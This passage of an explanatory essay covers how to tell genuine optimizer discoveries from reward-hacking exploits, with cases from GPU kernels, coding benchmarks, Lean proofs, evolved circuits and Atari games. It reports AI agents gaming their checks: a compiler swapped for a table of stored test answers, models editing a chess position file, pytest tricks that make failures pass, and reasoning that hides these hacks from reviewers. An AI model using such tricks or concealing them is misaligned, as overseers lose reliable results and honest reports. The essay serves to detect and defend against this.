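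By this definition, 73.8% of the kernel results were reward hacking. The figure was 46.8% on ten problems from ALE-Bench, a set of difficult scheduling and packing tasks. For these problems, the visible score came from a few test cases and the hidden score from the full set.

Many of these results may not be exploits. If an operation takes up 2% of training time, doubling its speed saves only 1%, which measurement noise could easily hide. A kernel that works well for running a model but doesn't support training also counts as reward hacking, although somebody might want it just for running models. On ALE-Bench, a program can do well on a few cases by luck, which is another instance of the optimizer's curse. The figures are better evidence of how often gains disappear on a more realistic measure than of how often agents exploit a flaw.

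The gap between visible and real results on KernelBench grew with more searching, from 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps to 57.8 after 100. The abstract describes these figures as the share of results that were reward hacking, but the main text describes them as the share of tasks with a visible gain minus the share with a real one. The two descriptions match only if every kernel that sped up training also beat the reference by itself.

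The researchers also had agents review their own work for signs of exploits. When each step had a 15% chance of triggering a review, the KernelBench rate fell from 78.5% to 61.5%. With a 10% or 20% chance, it stayed near 80%, so the drop may be mostly noise. A review after every new best score reduced the KernelBench rate to 59.1% but raised the ALE-Bench rate from 44.1% to 64.8%. Self-review therefore seems a poor substitute for an outside evaluator.

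These rates depend on the agent as well as the task. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* used the same design on 38 pairs of kernels and training set-ups and found that reward hacking declined along a series of agents that had rewritten their own software. The score used to select those agents didn't measure reward hacking.

### A compiler made from a list of answers

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks with two sets of tests. The visible tests cover one feature at a time, and the hidden tests combine features that the instructions already require.

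One task was to write a compiler, which translates C programs into instructions a computer can run. During one search, an agent wrote a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The agent later ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored their outputs in a table of 2,900 lines. Its new version looked up each program in the table and returned the stored output. This version passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones, but the search chose it over the genuine compiler because it had access only to the visible scores.

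Most failures on the hidden tests were less clearly exploits. Agents building a database often wrote separate code for each type of query, and the pieces couldn't work together. One such program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. Its perfect score depended on the visible tests never combining features, so in that sense it exploited a gap in them, but it was also an ordinary unfinished program. Zhao and colleagues count both deliberate exploits and failures like this one in the same "reward hacking gap", but say deliberate exploits were rare.

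### Conditions checked only at sample points

In mathematics, optimizers often exploit evaluators that only approximate an exact condition. AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, uses language models to rewrite programs that search for mathematical objects. *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) describes tests of the system on 67 problems and reports a "cheating phenomenon". Some solutions exploited evaluators that checked a condition only at separate points when it had to hold everywhere. Others exploited unreliable answers from cheap language models.

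An invented example shows how the first kind works. Suppose a function f(x) must never be negative between 0 and 1, and the evaluator checks it at 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1. The function

f(x) = −sin²(100πx)

is zero at all 101 points and negative everywhere between them. If negative values raise the score, a search can drift towards functions like this one.

Checking a few random points would show that this function goes negative, but it could miss a single narrow dip in another function. To rule out such dips, a researcher needs a limit on how fast the function changes. If its slope is never steeper than L and the points are a distance h apart, the function can fall at most L × h / 2 below the smaller of two neighbouring values. So if every checked value is at least L × h / 2, the function can't be negative anywhere. In the example, L is 100π, or about 314, and h is 0.01, so every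 checked value would have to be at least 1.57. They are all zero, so the function fails. A genuine solution might also fail if its values come close to zero, but a finer grid lowers the required minimum.

### Twenty-six circles

Optimizers can also exploit tolerances for rounding errors. In one packing problem, the goal is to place 26 circles inside a square with sides of length 1 so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. The circles may touch but not overlap. Because computers round numbers, an evaluator might accept overlaps of up to 0.000001 and let circles extend outside the square by the same amount. An optimizer can then raise its score a little by making the circles slightly too large.

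Shrinking every radius by 0.000001 removes this advantage. A circle that stuck out by at most that amount now fits, and two circles that overlapped by at most that amount no longer overlap, because their combined radii fall by twice as much. The sum of the 26 radii falls by 0.000026.

The repaired packing still beats a valid record if the original beat it by 0.001, but falls short if the original margin was only 0.00001. In the second case, the claim remains unproven but could still be true, because shrinking only the overlapping circles might lower the score less.

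A researcher can then check the repaired packing with no tolerance at all. Every ordinary number that a computer stores is exactly equal to some fraction. Circles i and j, with centres (x_i, y_i) and (x_j, y_j) and radii r_i and r_j, don't overlap if

(x_i − x_j)² + (y_i − y_j)² ≥ (r_i + r_j)²

This form avoids square roots, so software that calculates with fractions can test it without rounding. There are 325 pairs of circles to test and 104 distances to the sides of the square. Anyone can write this check in a few lines without looking at the original evaluator.

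### What a Lean proof guarantees

Most mathematical claims cover infinitely many cases, so no list of calculations can settle them. A researcher can instead ask for a formal proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematical statements and proofs. Lean's core program, called the kernel (unrelated to GPU kernels), checks that each step follows from the rules of logic and a few standard axioms.

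Georgiev and colleagues used Lean in this way for a problem about Kakeya sets, which contain a line in every direction. They work in a finite space where each coordinate is a whole number from 0 to p − 1, for a prime p, and the aim is to make the set as small as possible. AlphaEvolve found a three-dimensional construction, and an AI system called Deep Think derived a formula for its size when p leaves a remainder of 1 on division by 4:

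p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8

For p = 5, the formula gives 53 of the 125 points, which matches the count from building the set directly. Agreement at several primes gave the researchers some confidence in the formula. To be certain, they used a third system, AlphaProof, to turn Deep Think's argument into a Lean proof.

In four dimensions, neither check worked, because the mathematics in the proof was too difficult for AlphaProof and there was no exact formula to compare with a count. The researchers had to check the argument by hand. A failure to produce a Lean proof is therefore weak evidence against a result.

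The software that handles the proof also needs protection against exploits. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) ask AI systems to prove or disprove 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026. A system could try to leave a gap marked with a placeholder, redefine a term so that the conjecture becomes trivial, or switch off the kernel's checks. Adamczewski and Bloom therefore use a separate program that compares the submitted statement and its definitions with trusted copies, rejects extra axioms, and runs the whole proof through the kernel again. They still have to trust the kernel, this program, and the barrier that isolates it from the submission.

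A valid proof can also prove the wrong theorem. One of the 68 conjectures says that for every whole number n above 2, there are positive whole numbers x < y < z with

4/n = 1/x + 1/y + 1/z

Suppose somebody wrote this in Lean using whole-number division, which drops the remainder. Then 4/n would be 0 for every n from 5 upwards, and 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 would also be 0, so x = 2, y = 3 and z = 4 would satisfy the equation. For n = 3 or 4, x = 1, y = 2 and z = 3 would work. Lean would accept a proof of a few lines, but the real conjecture would still be open.

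Lean cannot detect when a formal statement differs from the intended one, so a mathematician has to compare the two. Adamczewski and Bloom took 50 of their statements from a public library. Software drafted the other 18, and Bloom, who runs a website that collects these problems, reviewed each of them.

Sometimes the intended statement is unclear. Adamczewski and Bloom mention another problem by Paul Erdős that refers to the "density" of a set, meaning roughly the share of whole numbers that belong to it. This share may never settle on one value as the numbers grow, so mathematicians also define an upper and a lower density. An AI agent disproved the statement for exact density and proved it for upper density, and the version for lower density is still open. Both proofs can be valid because they use different definitions of density.

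### How independent is the second evaluator?

Two evaluators can share a flaw even if different people write them separately. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment in which students at two universities separately wrote 27 programs from the same specification. The programs had to decide from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. The researchers ran all of them on a million inputs. Most programs rarely failed, but two or more failed on the same input far more often than they would have if failures were independent. Some inputs, such as unusual arrangements of points, were harder to handle correctly.

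A second evaluator is still useful, since one program often succeeds where another fails. But researchers can't multiply the two evaluators' error rates as if their errors were independent.

In the earlier example, a score of 6 that held up on a second run was about equally likely to come from an exploit or a breakthrough. Suppose a second evaluator accepts every breakthrough and, if its flaws are unrelated to the first evaluator's, 10% of exploits. A pass then lowers the chance of an exploit from 50% to 0.1 / 1.1, or 9%. If half of the exploits instead rely on a flaw that both evaluators share, the second one accepts all of those and 10% of the rest, or 55% of exploits. A pass then lowers the chance only to 0.55 / 1.55, or 35%. Passing a third evaluator with the same shared flaw lowers it only to 34%, compared with 1% if all the flaws were unrelated.

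Zhao and colleagues show why different kinds of tests matter more than additional tests. They tested a C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision. The compiler passed all of the more than 900 programs in the well-known test suite its developers had used. On the 299 hidden tests of SpecBench, it passed 83.3%, failing about 50. Of these tests, 238 used valid programs (150 from the suite it already passed and 88 that combined features), and the compiler passed over 97% of them. The other 61 used invalid programs that a compiler should reject, and they accounted for more than 40 of the failures. The original suite had never tested whether the compiler rejects invalid code, so more tests of the same type would not have revealed the problem.

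A second evaluator that works differently is often more useful than another version of the first. *KernelArmor* (2026) describes a tool that looks for memory errors in GPU kernels. The tool rejected a kernel with a 6.4x speedup because the kernel multiplied the batch size by the number of groups, and at a batch size of 2^27 the product overflowed a signed integer. With 16 groups, for example, the product is 2^31, one more than a 32-bit signed integer can hold. Comparing outputs at ordinary batch sizes would not have revealed the overflow.

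*KernelArmor* found the tool most useful during the search, when an agent can use its feedback to write safer kernels. But after eight rounds of this feedback, the agent may also have learned what the tool misses, and the tool would then no longer be an independent check on the final kernel.

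## Finding out what a solution relies on

A second evaluator can show that a score doesn't hold up elsewhere, but not where the score came from. To find that out, researchers examine the solution itself. They can read its code, study a record of what it did, or disable one part at a time and score it again, which is called ablation or lesioning. If the score falls, the solution relied on the disabled part, and researchers then ask whether the task-setter would accept a solution that does.

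### A chip that tells two tones apart

The best-known case comes from *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (Thompson, 1996). Adrian Thompson used evolution to find a circuit that could tell a 1 kHz square wave from a 10 kHz one. Its output had to stay at 5 volts for one tone and 0 volts for the other. The circuits ran on a field-programmable gate array, a chip that software can rewire, and used a 10 × 10 corner of its 64 × 64 cells. Many people thought the task was impossible. Each cell reacts within a few nanoseconds, about 100,000 times faster than the tones repeat, and Thompson provided no clock or external timing component.

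Each candidate was a string of 1,800 bits that set up the 100 cells. Thompson's equipment loaded it onto the real chip, played ten half-second bursts of the two tones in random order, and scored the difference between the average output voltages for each tone. At first, circuits that passed the input straight to the output scored slightly above zero, and the search got stuck on them. He adjusted the scoring so that these circuits scored zero. After about 4,100 generations, the best circuit's output looked perfect on an oscilloscope.

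Thompson then looked for the parts the circuit needed. On the circuit diagram, only about half of the cells and wires had a connected path to the output. A program then picked a cell at random, clamped its output to a constant 0 or 1, and scored the circuit again. It released the cell if the score fell and left it clamped otherwise, then moved on to another. This left 32 cells unclamped.

Some of the cells that Thompson couldn't clamp without impairing the circuit had no connected path to the output in the diagram, so they should have been irrelevant. Clamping one in the top-left corner had a small effect, such as stray pulses or a short delay when the tone changed. Clamping one at the bottom right badly disrupted the circuit, even though that cell's output wasn't connected to anything. Thompson suggested that these cells affected their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or electromagnetic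 coupling. Lehman and colleagues present the coupling as established, but Thompson offered it only as a possibility.

Ablation showed which cells mattered but not how they measured time. The timing became harder to explain when later measurements showed that the circuit responds correctly within 200 nanoseconds of the end of a pulse, even though its feedback loops seem to be inactive during the pulse. In *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, Bird and Layzell attribute the timing to a subtle analogue property of the chip, possibly stray capacitance.

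### Temperature, other chips and the verdict

The chip stayed within about 5 degrees of 31°C during evolution, and the final circuit worked perfectly across that range. It gave a steady 5 volts for any frequency above 4.5 kHz and a steady 0 below 1.6 kHz, which left a good margin for both tones. Thompson then heated the chip to 43°C with a light bulb and cooled it to 23.5°C by opening the laboratory windows. Both changes shifted the switching frequencies enough that the output for one of the two tones was no longer quite steady. With no clock, the circuit can measure time only by the behaviour of its components, which changes with temperature.

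In the 1996 paper, Thompson moved the circuits to a different region of the same chip, a milder test than moving them to another chip. The best circuit's score fell by about 7%. Another circuit from the same population came within 0.1% of a perfect score there, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance. The best circuit also performed worse on a different chip of the same type, though people often say that it worked only on the chip it evolved on.

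Thompson wanted to see what evolution would produce if it could use all the physical behaviour of a real chip. The circuit is a discovery for that purpose, because it tells the tones apart on real hardware, and Lehman and colleagues list it among legitimate solutions. It would be an exploit for a company that wanted to load the design onto thousands of chips, because its score came from tests on one chip in a narrow range of temperatures. Thompson called this the outstanding problem with his approach. He proposed scoring each candidate on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages.

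### An oscillator that worked as a radio

Sometimes the part that matters lies outside the solution. Paul Layzell evolved circuits of ten transistors that were supposed to oscillate at 25 kHz without the capacitors that engineers normally use for timing. As Bird and Layzell describe it, the score was

score = a + k × (f_min / f_max) × (f_target − |f_target − f|)

Here a is the strength of the output, f is its average frequency, f_min and f_max are the lowest and highest of 20 frequency readings, and k is a constant. The ratio rewards a steady frequency. A circuit at 60 Hz or below scored only a, so that it couldn't earn credit for picking up 50 Hz mains hum. Layzell rewarded strength even when the output was noise, because random networks of transistors almost never oscillate and the search would otherwise have had nothing to improve.

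Ten of the 20 runs produced oscillators within 1% of the target. Some other circuits also scored well, but an oscilloscope showed that their signals were weak and changed frequency rapidly. These circuits seem to have been amplifying radio signals from nearby computers, with the tracks on the printed circuit board serving as an aerial. Scoring used 20 readings taken over only 2 milliseconds, and the radio signals were steady enough over that time to score well. In many of the circuits that didn't oscillate, the output voltage rose when someone put a hand near the board and fell if that person was earthed, which fits an input sensitive enough to pick up radio. Switching off the computers would be the most direct test of this explanation.

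These radios are exploits if the aim is an oscillator, but Bird and Layzell valued them as rare examples of devices that had acquired a new kind of sensor without anyone specifying what to sense.

In earlier experiments, Layzell found circuits that stopped working when he unplugged the oscilloscope he was using to observe them. One such circuit worked in a simulation that replaced the oscilloscope with a resistance, which showed that the circuit had been using the oscilloscope as a path to ground.

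Some of the successful oscillators stopped when someone disconnected a soldering iron on a nearby workbench. They did not need the iron, because after a reload they worked whether it was on or off. However, they failed if the software set the board's switches in a different order. Bird and Layzell think the circuits depended on a starting condition, such as a stored charge. Disconnecting the iron probably caused a tiny disturbance in the power supply that upset this condition.

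### An organism that counted its steps

Grabowski, Bryson and colleagues (2013), in *A Case Study of the De Novo Evolution*, studied digital organisms that followed a trail of food across a grid. Each new step along the trail doubled an organism's bonus, and each step off the trail cancelled one doubling. Organisms could sense turns but could find the end of the trail only by stepping past it, so one wrong step seemed unavoidable. But in one of 50 populations, an organism evolved that took no wrong steps when completing trails with right turns.

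The researchers first tested the organism on unfamiliar trails. When they lengthened a familiar right-turn trail, it turned back before the end. Its code showed that it was repeating a loop that took one step and added one to a count, and that it left the loop after 127 steps. The right-turn trails used during evolution all happened to have 127 steps after the third turn. On a longer, unfamiliar trail, the organism followed the whole path and so appeared to succeed, but a record of its execution showed that it was stuck in the loop and never copied itself.

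Grabowski and colleagues also replaced each of the loop's 16 instructions in turn with one that does nothing. The instruction that adds one to the count seemed unnecessary on right-turn trails, where the organism counts its steps, but necessary on left-turn trails, where it only counts how often it has rotated on the spot. The execution records showed that the count did matter on right-turn trails, because without the instruction the organism missed the second turn and wandered off. But it could still leave the loop by another route and copy itself, and the test had evidently registered the copying. On left-turn trails there was no other way out of the loop.

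Replacing an instruction was safer than deleting it. The organism stopped counting at 128, a number it got from the position of one instruction in its own code. Deleting any earlier instruction would have moved that one to position 127 and made the organism turn back a step early, even if the deleted instruction had nothing to do with counting.

Lehman and colleagues list the step counter as a legitimate solution. They treat the networks that relied on strictly alternating food and poison as a case of bad scoring, although both solutions depended on a pattern that the researchers hadn't intended. The distinction makes sense because Grabowski and colleagues were studying how organisms evolve to use memory, and counting steps uses memory, whereas the networks avoided the learning that their designers wanted to study. The step counter would also be an exploit if the goal were an organism that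 could follow any trail.

### Removing transistors from a known design

Nobody knows in advance how an evolved solution works, so it is hard to tell whether ablation has led to the right explanation. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tried the method on something engineers already understood, a simulated MOS 6502 processor from the 1970s running Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They removed each of its 3,510 transistors in turn and checked whether each game would still start.

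About 1,560 of the removals stopped all three games, and about the same number had no effect on any of them. The remaining few hundred stopped only one or two games. The transistors carry out general operations such as adding numbers, so one game may fail alone because it is the only one that needs a particular operation to start. Someone who didn't know the design might wrongly conclude that a transistor needed only for Donkey Kong was specific to that game.

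The individual results are correct, because the game doesn't start without that transistor, but they don't show that the transistor's purpose is to run the game. This seriously limits what such tests can reveal about how a solution works. It matters less for identifying exploits, where the researcher only needs to know whether the score depends on something the task-setter would reject. But many parts are necessary to any solution, so a fall in the score is weak evidence of an exploit by itself. Where possible, disabling the same thing in a trusted reference solution helps to separate general damage from a suspicious dependence.

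### Backups and small effects

A part can also matter even though removing it changes nothing. If a program can copy the answer from either of two files, deleting one file has no effect. Removing parts in pairs can reveal this. Let S be the full score, S_A and S_B the scores without part A and without part B, and S_AB the score without either. Then

interaction = S_A + S_B − S − S_AB

The interaction is zero if each part adds its own share to the score. With the two files, a program might score 100 with either one missing and 0 with both missing, so the interaction is 100 + 100 − 100 − 0 = 100. A large positive number means one part backs up the other. If the solution needs both parts, it scores 0 in all three tests and the interaction is −100. Single ablations would then make each part seem responsible for the whole score.

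The time needed to test every pair grows quickly with the number of parts. Thompson's 100 cells form 4,950 pairs, which would take about seven hours at his five seconds per evaluation. Groups of three would take more than nine days. The 6502 has over six million pairs of transistors.

Thompson's program avoided much of this work by leaving harmless clamps in place. Once it has disabled one of two parts that back each other up, testing the other shows that it is needed. Which of the two it keeps depends on the order of the tests, so the program finds one set of parts that works, and there may be others. Running the program several times, as Thompson did, can show how much the set varies.

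Thompson's method had trouble detecting small effects. Clamping some cells in the top-left corner lowered the score too little to detect, but clamping all of them caused a noticeable loss. If noise hides any loss below 0.5%, for example, 20 cells that each contribute 0.3% will all look useless, although together they contribute 6%. He dealt with this by watching the oscilloscope for several minutes to catch occasional stray pulses. Comparing each reduced version with the original solution, not just the previous version, also catches losses that build up.

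In a restoring test, the reverse of ablation, the researcher puts a part back into a disabled solution, or adds it to one that never had it, and checks whether the score rises. This shows whether the part is enough to produce the score when everything else stays the same, while ablation shows whether the solution needs the part at all. Layzell's simulated resistance was a restoring test because it restored only one property of the oscilloscope.

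### Suspicious code in a passing program

For AI systems that write code, the quickest check is to search a submission for known tricks. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) describes a search for three. The study's ordinary evaluator uses pytest, a common Python testing tool, which runs the submitted code and loads any settings files included with it. The three tricks are quitting with a success code before a test fails, returning an object that counts as equal to anything, and including a settings file that makes pytest report failures as passes.

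Finding one of these tricks doesn't prove that it produced the pass. The suspicious code may never run, may have no effect on the tests, or may be unnecessary because the solution is correct. Hu and colleagues therefore built a strict evaluator that doesn't use pytest. It calls the solution directly in a separate process and compares the answer with the expected one as text, which blocks all three tricks. Passing the loose evaluator and failing the strict one isn't conclusive either, since the strict one may reject a program for an unrelated reason. They count a submission as a confirmed reward hack only if:

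- its code contains a known mechanism
- it passes the loose evaluator
- it fails the strict evaluator

The researchers inspected 400 submissions that met this criterion, 200 that quit early and 200 that used a settings file. All were reward hacks, so the true rate of false alarms among such submissions is probably below about 0.75%. But they sampled only flagged submissions, so the result can't be used to estimate how many hacks the criterion misses. It certainly misses some, because two of the models they trained sometimes wrote the expected answers directly into their programs. This trick isn't on the list, and it also works on the strict evaluator, which uses the same test inputs.

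The criterion could also be wrong by coincidence, if a correct program contains a harmless trick and the strict evaluator rejects the program for another reason. A researcher can settle such a case by ablation, deleting the trick and running the program on the loose evaluator again. If it still passes, it didn't need the trick. The restoring test adds the trick to a program known to be wrong. If that program then passes, the trick is enough to pass the loose evaluator.

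The model's own account of its work is less reliable. Hu and colleagues trained models on documents about the testing software and then rewarded them for passing the loose evaluator. A judge model, which can make mistakes, found that the written reasoning hid or disguised the trick in about 30% of confirmed hacks for two Qwen models and in nearly all of them for a Llama and a Gemma model. Comments in the code can also mislead. When copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro worked in a chain, each using the previous one's programs as examples, comments defending an early exit became more common and more persuasive. Most of the AI reviewers in the study also accepted more hacks when they could see that a submission had passed, which is a good reason to have reviewers judge the code before they see its score.

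## Separating game and emulator bugs from new strategies

Video games are popular test problems for optimizers, partly because they have built-in scores. Researchers rarely run an old game on its original hardware, so a bug that produces a surprising score could be in any of several programs, including the game and the emulator.

An odd score can come from any of these places:

- the learning code, which passes the agent's moves to the game, adds up its points and ends each attempt
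- the emulator, a program that imitates the original machine so that the game runs on a modern computer
- the game program itself, including its developers' mistakes
- the rules as the developers intended them, which may reward play that nobody thought of

Language-model agents can sometimes access the learning code. In 2025, Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies AI risks, asked language models to beat a strong chess program, and some of them edited the file that stored the position. Replaying their recorded moves on an ordinary chessboard would expose the edit, because the moves don't lead to the edited position.

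At the other extreme, a strategy can look strange without exploiting a bug. In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) trained agents on eight games for the Atari 2600, a 1970s console. In *Alien*, an agent picked up an item that made it invincible, then waited where new enemies appeared and collected points for killing them. This strategy neglects the game's main aim, but the game's scoring rewards it.

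### Two tricks in Q\*bert

In Q\*bert, the player hops around a pyramid of cubes and must change each cube's colour by landing on it, while avoiding enemies such as Coily, a purple spring. Chrabaszcz and colleagues used a simple evolutionary algorithm. In each generation, it made 798 randomly altered copies of a neural network with 1.7 million parameters, scored each copy on one game, and combined the best 50 into the next network. A game could last up to 100,000 frames, or about 28 minutes.

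One agent scored some points and then stopped progressing through the level. It waited until Coily was next to it, then jumped off the pyramid. Coily followed and died, which earned the agent points, and the agent kept repeating this.

Accounts differ on whether the jump used up a life. Chrabaszcz and colleagues write that the agent lost a life and earned it back with the points for killing Coily, which would be a clever trade within the rules. Lehman and colleagues, whose co-authors include Chrabaszcz and Hutter, say that the game failed to count the lost life because of a known bug. Players' experience supports the second account. Atari Compendium's *Q\*BERT*, a list of the game's tricks and bugs, describes a human version in which the player jumps off to the right of the top cube with Coily close behind. The player loses no life and can pass 100,000 points without leaving the first pyramid.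 The agent jumps left from a different cube and also loses no life.

The other trick earned far more points. An agent finished the first level and kept hopping about, seemingly at random. The game didn't move on to the next level, but the cubes blinked and the score kept rising until the time limit, reaching nearly a million. Lehman and colleagues put the previous best at around 24,000. The game's own counter only goes up to 99,999, so only the software around the game held the full total. The counter rolled over many times, though, so the total wasn't just an adding mistake in that software.

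The agent couldn't perform the trick reliably. Chrabaszcz and colleagues ran the same network 30 times, with up to 30 random idle moves at the start of each game, and 22 of the games ended with low scores. The mean was 263,242 and the standard deviation 433,050, which is about what eight games near 970,000 and 22 games of a few thousand would give. The median would have hidden the trick. The repeats show that the trick is fragile, but a difficult, legitimate strategy could be just as fragile.

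### Finding the faulty program

By early April, about a month after the news broke, an Atari player had posted a video of himself triggering the Qbert bug on his own console. Other players had suspected the emulator. In *Qbert infinite points* (2018), a forum thread started by mckafka99, one player tried to move after completing the level and couldn't. Another pointed out that the benchmark ran on an old version of Stella, an Atari emulator.

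According to Atari Compendium, repeating the agent's exact moves, on a real cartridge or on the Stella emulator, produces a red Coily, and then the next round starts normally. The trick works if the player pauses briefly before the first jump after completing the level. Someone who stopped after replaying the exact moves once on a console would have wrongly blamed the emulator.

The fault seems to be in the game program. In *AI beats Qbert in all new way*, a thread LS650 started in 2018, a player suggested in 2020 how the bug might work. The game stores the horizontal positions of falling objects, one for each row of the pyramid, and the next memory location holds the countdown that ends the level. Coily sometimes moves two squares at once. If that takes him one row below the bottom of the pyramid, the game would keep writing his position over the countdown, which would then never reach zero.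 The player called this "just a theory" and hadn't tested it. Watching that memory location while the cubes blink would show whether it is right.

In *AI finds novel way to beat classic Q\*bert Atari video game*, the BBC quotes Warren Davis, who worked on the original arcade version. He said the game's behavior "certainly doesn't look right" but that he didn't expect the arcade version to do the same. He also said he didn't know the Atari version's code, so his opinion is only modest evidence. Two players said on the forum that they had seen the bug on real machines before, but they reported this only after seeing the agent's video.

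### Replaying the inputs elsewhere

Speedrunners have the most practice at this kind of check. A tool-assisted speedrun is a list of controller inputs prepared in an emulator, often frame by frame, to play a game faster or more precisely than any human could. TASVideos, a website that publishes these runs, explains how to confirm that one works on the original machine. In this process, called console verification, a small device replaces the controller and feeds the inputs to a real console.

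A researcher can check an agent's game in much the same way, starting with the cheapest test:

1. Save the inputs, the starting state, the emulator version and the exact copy of the game, then replay the inputs in the original set-up. If the result changes, something is still uncontrolled.
2. Replay them in the emulator without the learning code, and read the score off the screen.
3. Replay them in a second emulator.
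4. Replay them on another revision of the game. If the trick works on only one revision, it probably depends on a bug that the developers fixed or introduced.
5. Replay them on the original hardware.
6. Ask the developers and expert players whether they know the trick and whether they consider it fair.

The researcher should replay the recorded inputs instead of letting the agent play again. The agent reacts to what is on the screen, so a small visual difference could make it play differently.

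Some published speedruns have turned out to be impossible on a real console. *Submission #4310* (morningpee, 2014) reached the maximum score of 999,999 in the Atari game *Seaquest* in under 1 minute 40 seconds, using a glitch in which the player's submarine keeps colliding with an enemy submarine. Years later, Lobsterzelda explained in *Submission #7064* that the glitch depended on an emulator error. On a real console, the player dies before getting far enough into the collision to trigger it. Lobsterzelda's replacement run took about 17 minutes, roughly ten times as long.

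In *Impossible TASes*, Alyosha found a similar problem in a run of *Paperboy* on the NES, Nintendo's 1980s console. The game chooses which houses are customers based on how long the console takes to reach a certain point in the code after it is switched on. The emulator got this time badly wrong, so the run used an arrangement of houses that no real console would produce. Both runs had looked fine, and Alyosha writes that for three years players had assumed the *Seaquest* run was correct.

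### Why a failed replay proves little

If a trick works on the original console, it isn't caused by an emulator bug. But when a replay of recorded inputs fails on the console, the reason may be unrelated to the trick. Most emulators record one input per frame, while a game may read the controller several times in a frame or not at all, and TASVideos warns that this can put the replay out of sync. Nintendo 64 emulators have reproduced the console's timing so poorly that most published runs are unlikely to work on it.

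A run can give different results even on the same console. TASVideos' *Console De-Verified* describes a game that seeds its random numbers with whatever is in memory when the machine starts, so a run can work perfectly once and fail after a restart. TASVideos also records a player's three attempts at a run of *Mega Man X* on a real console. The run lost sync with the game during the same fight each time, with slightly different results. This variation suggests a timing problem, although it doesn't rule out a faulty trick as well.

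Players ran into this problem with the Sega Genesis game *Gods*. In *Published movies that rely on emulator errors*, a thread started by Zeupar, one player reported that a glitch that ends the game early froze it on a better emulator. Someone proposed replaying the run on a real console, but another player objected that nearly all Genesis runs on the site lose sync on real consoles, so this one would probably fail before it reached the glitch. A third suggested testing the glitch by itself.

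Testing a trick alone, as the third player suggested, makes a failure stronger evidence of an emulator error. As an example with invented numbers, suppose there is a 50% chance that a trick depends on an emulator error, in which case it never works on a console. If a full replay of a real trick works only 30% of the time, a failed replay raises the chance of an emulator error to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.35), or 59%. If a real trick works 90% of the time when tested alone, a failed test raises the chance to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.05), or 91%.

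A real trick can also fail on an accurate emulator until its timing is changed. One glitch in *Mega Man* depends on an interrupt arriving between two steps, after the game switches to a different part of its memory but before it records which part it is using. The game then goes back to the wrong part. Alyosha tested a published run that used this glitch on two more accurate emulators, and it failed on both. On one of them, the interrupt came two instructions too early. Alyosha was unsure whether the glitch was possible at all, but then found a different set-up that worked on both emulators, so it would have been wrong to reject the glitch after the first failures.

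Looking up what players already know also helps. NESdev's *Game Bugs* lists faults in commercial games that occur on the real NES. In one game, graphics can load incorrectly when an interrupt arrives between two steps, so an emulator that shows the same garbled graphics is reproducing the console's behavior correctly.

### Games without an original machine

Many researchers write their own games or use recent ones, so they have no old console to compare with. Replaying the inputs can still expose an unstable simulation, but whether a behavior counts as a bug or a new strategy depends mostly on what the task-setter wanted.

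In the 2005 game *NERO*, players train teams of robots that evolve during play. Players can put up walls to teach the robots to walk around them. During development, the robots evolved a wiggle that let them walk up and over the walls. Lehman and colleagues trace this to a little-known bug in Torque, the commercial game engine that *NERO* runs on. The wiggle worked in the actual game, so the measurement was correct. It was still an exploit because it defeated the purpose of the walls, and the developers removed it.

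A program from a 1997 class at the University of Texas at Austin is harder to classify. The students wrote players for five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an infinite board. One entry, an evolved neural network, learned to open with a move extremely far away. Its opponents enlarged their stored boards to include that square, ran out of memory, crashed and lost. A board 100,000 squares on each side has 10 billion squares and needs 10 gigabytes of memory at one byte per square, far more than an ordinary computer of the time had.

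On an infinite board, a distant square is as legal as any other, though Lehman and colleagues call such moves "non-existent". If the aim was to win the tournament, the trick was a real solution, and it also revealed a flaw in the other programs. But the trick is not evidence of skill at tic-tac-toe, because an opponent that stored only the occupied squares would not have crashed, and the distant move would have wasted a turn. Games against such an opponent would test the network's skill.

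In OpenAI's 2019 hide-and-seek experiment, teams of simulated hiders and seekers learned to use boxes and ramps. When the hiders built shelters, some seekers climbed onto a box and rode it to the shelter, which became known as box surfing. This worked because the agents could push themselves along even when they weren't touching the ground. A real person standing on a box can't move it that way. But the simulator was working as programmed, and the hiders countered by locking the boxes in place first. OpenAI was studying how competition leads to new strategies, so box surfing is a genuine discovery for that purpose, though it would be an exploit if the aim were to train real robots.

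### When a bug counts as fair play

Speedrunners usually treat bugs in the game differently from bugs in the emulator. TASVideos forbids techniques that only work because of emulation bugs. ZeldaSpeedRuns' *Leaderboard Rules* allow glitches in almost all cases, and often encourage them, unless a run's category bans them. The distinction makes sense for a competition because anyone with a copy of the game can use its bugs, but console players can't use an emulator's.

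A bug that works on the original console can set a new record. Perfect Pacman's *New Developments on Barnstorming* (2018) describes an exploit in the Atari game Barnstorming that players first developed with an emulator. The writer then used it on a real console to finish in under 30 seconds. Some people took this as support for an older, disputed record by Todd Rogers, but the writer disagrees. A newly discovered bug can justify an earlier score only if the player used it.

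Benchmark designers can borrow the idea of categories. They can decide beforehand whether bugs in the original game count, publish the exact game and emulator versions, and report scores with and without any bug that turns up later. They also need to decide whose judgment to rely on. Developers and expert players can usually say whether a trick is known or breaks the spirit of a game, but they are less reliable at judging whether an unfamiliar strategy is good, as experts' first reactions to computer moves in Go and backgammon have shown.

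Under speedrunners' usual rules, the blinking cubes in Q\*bert would be legitimate, since the bug works on a real console. The search by Chrabaszcz and colleagues did very well as a way to find bugs. But the score of nearly a million is poor evidence that their method plays Q\*bert better than earlier ones. The method's other two long training runs averaged 16,673 and 5,137 points, both below the previous best of around 24,000.

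## Building the design and testing it in the physical world

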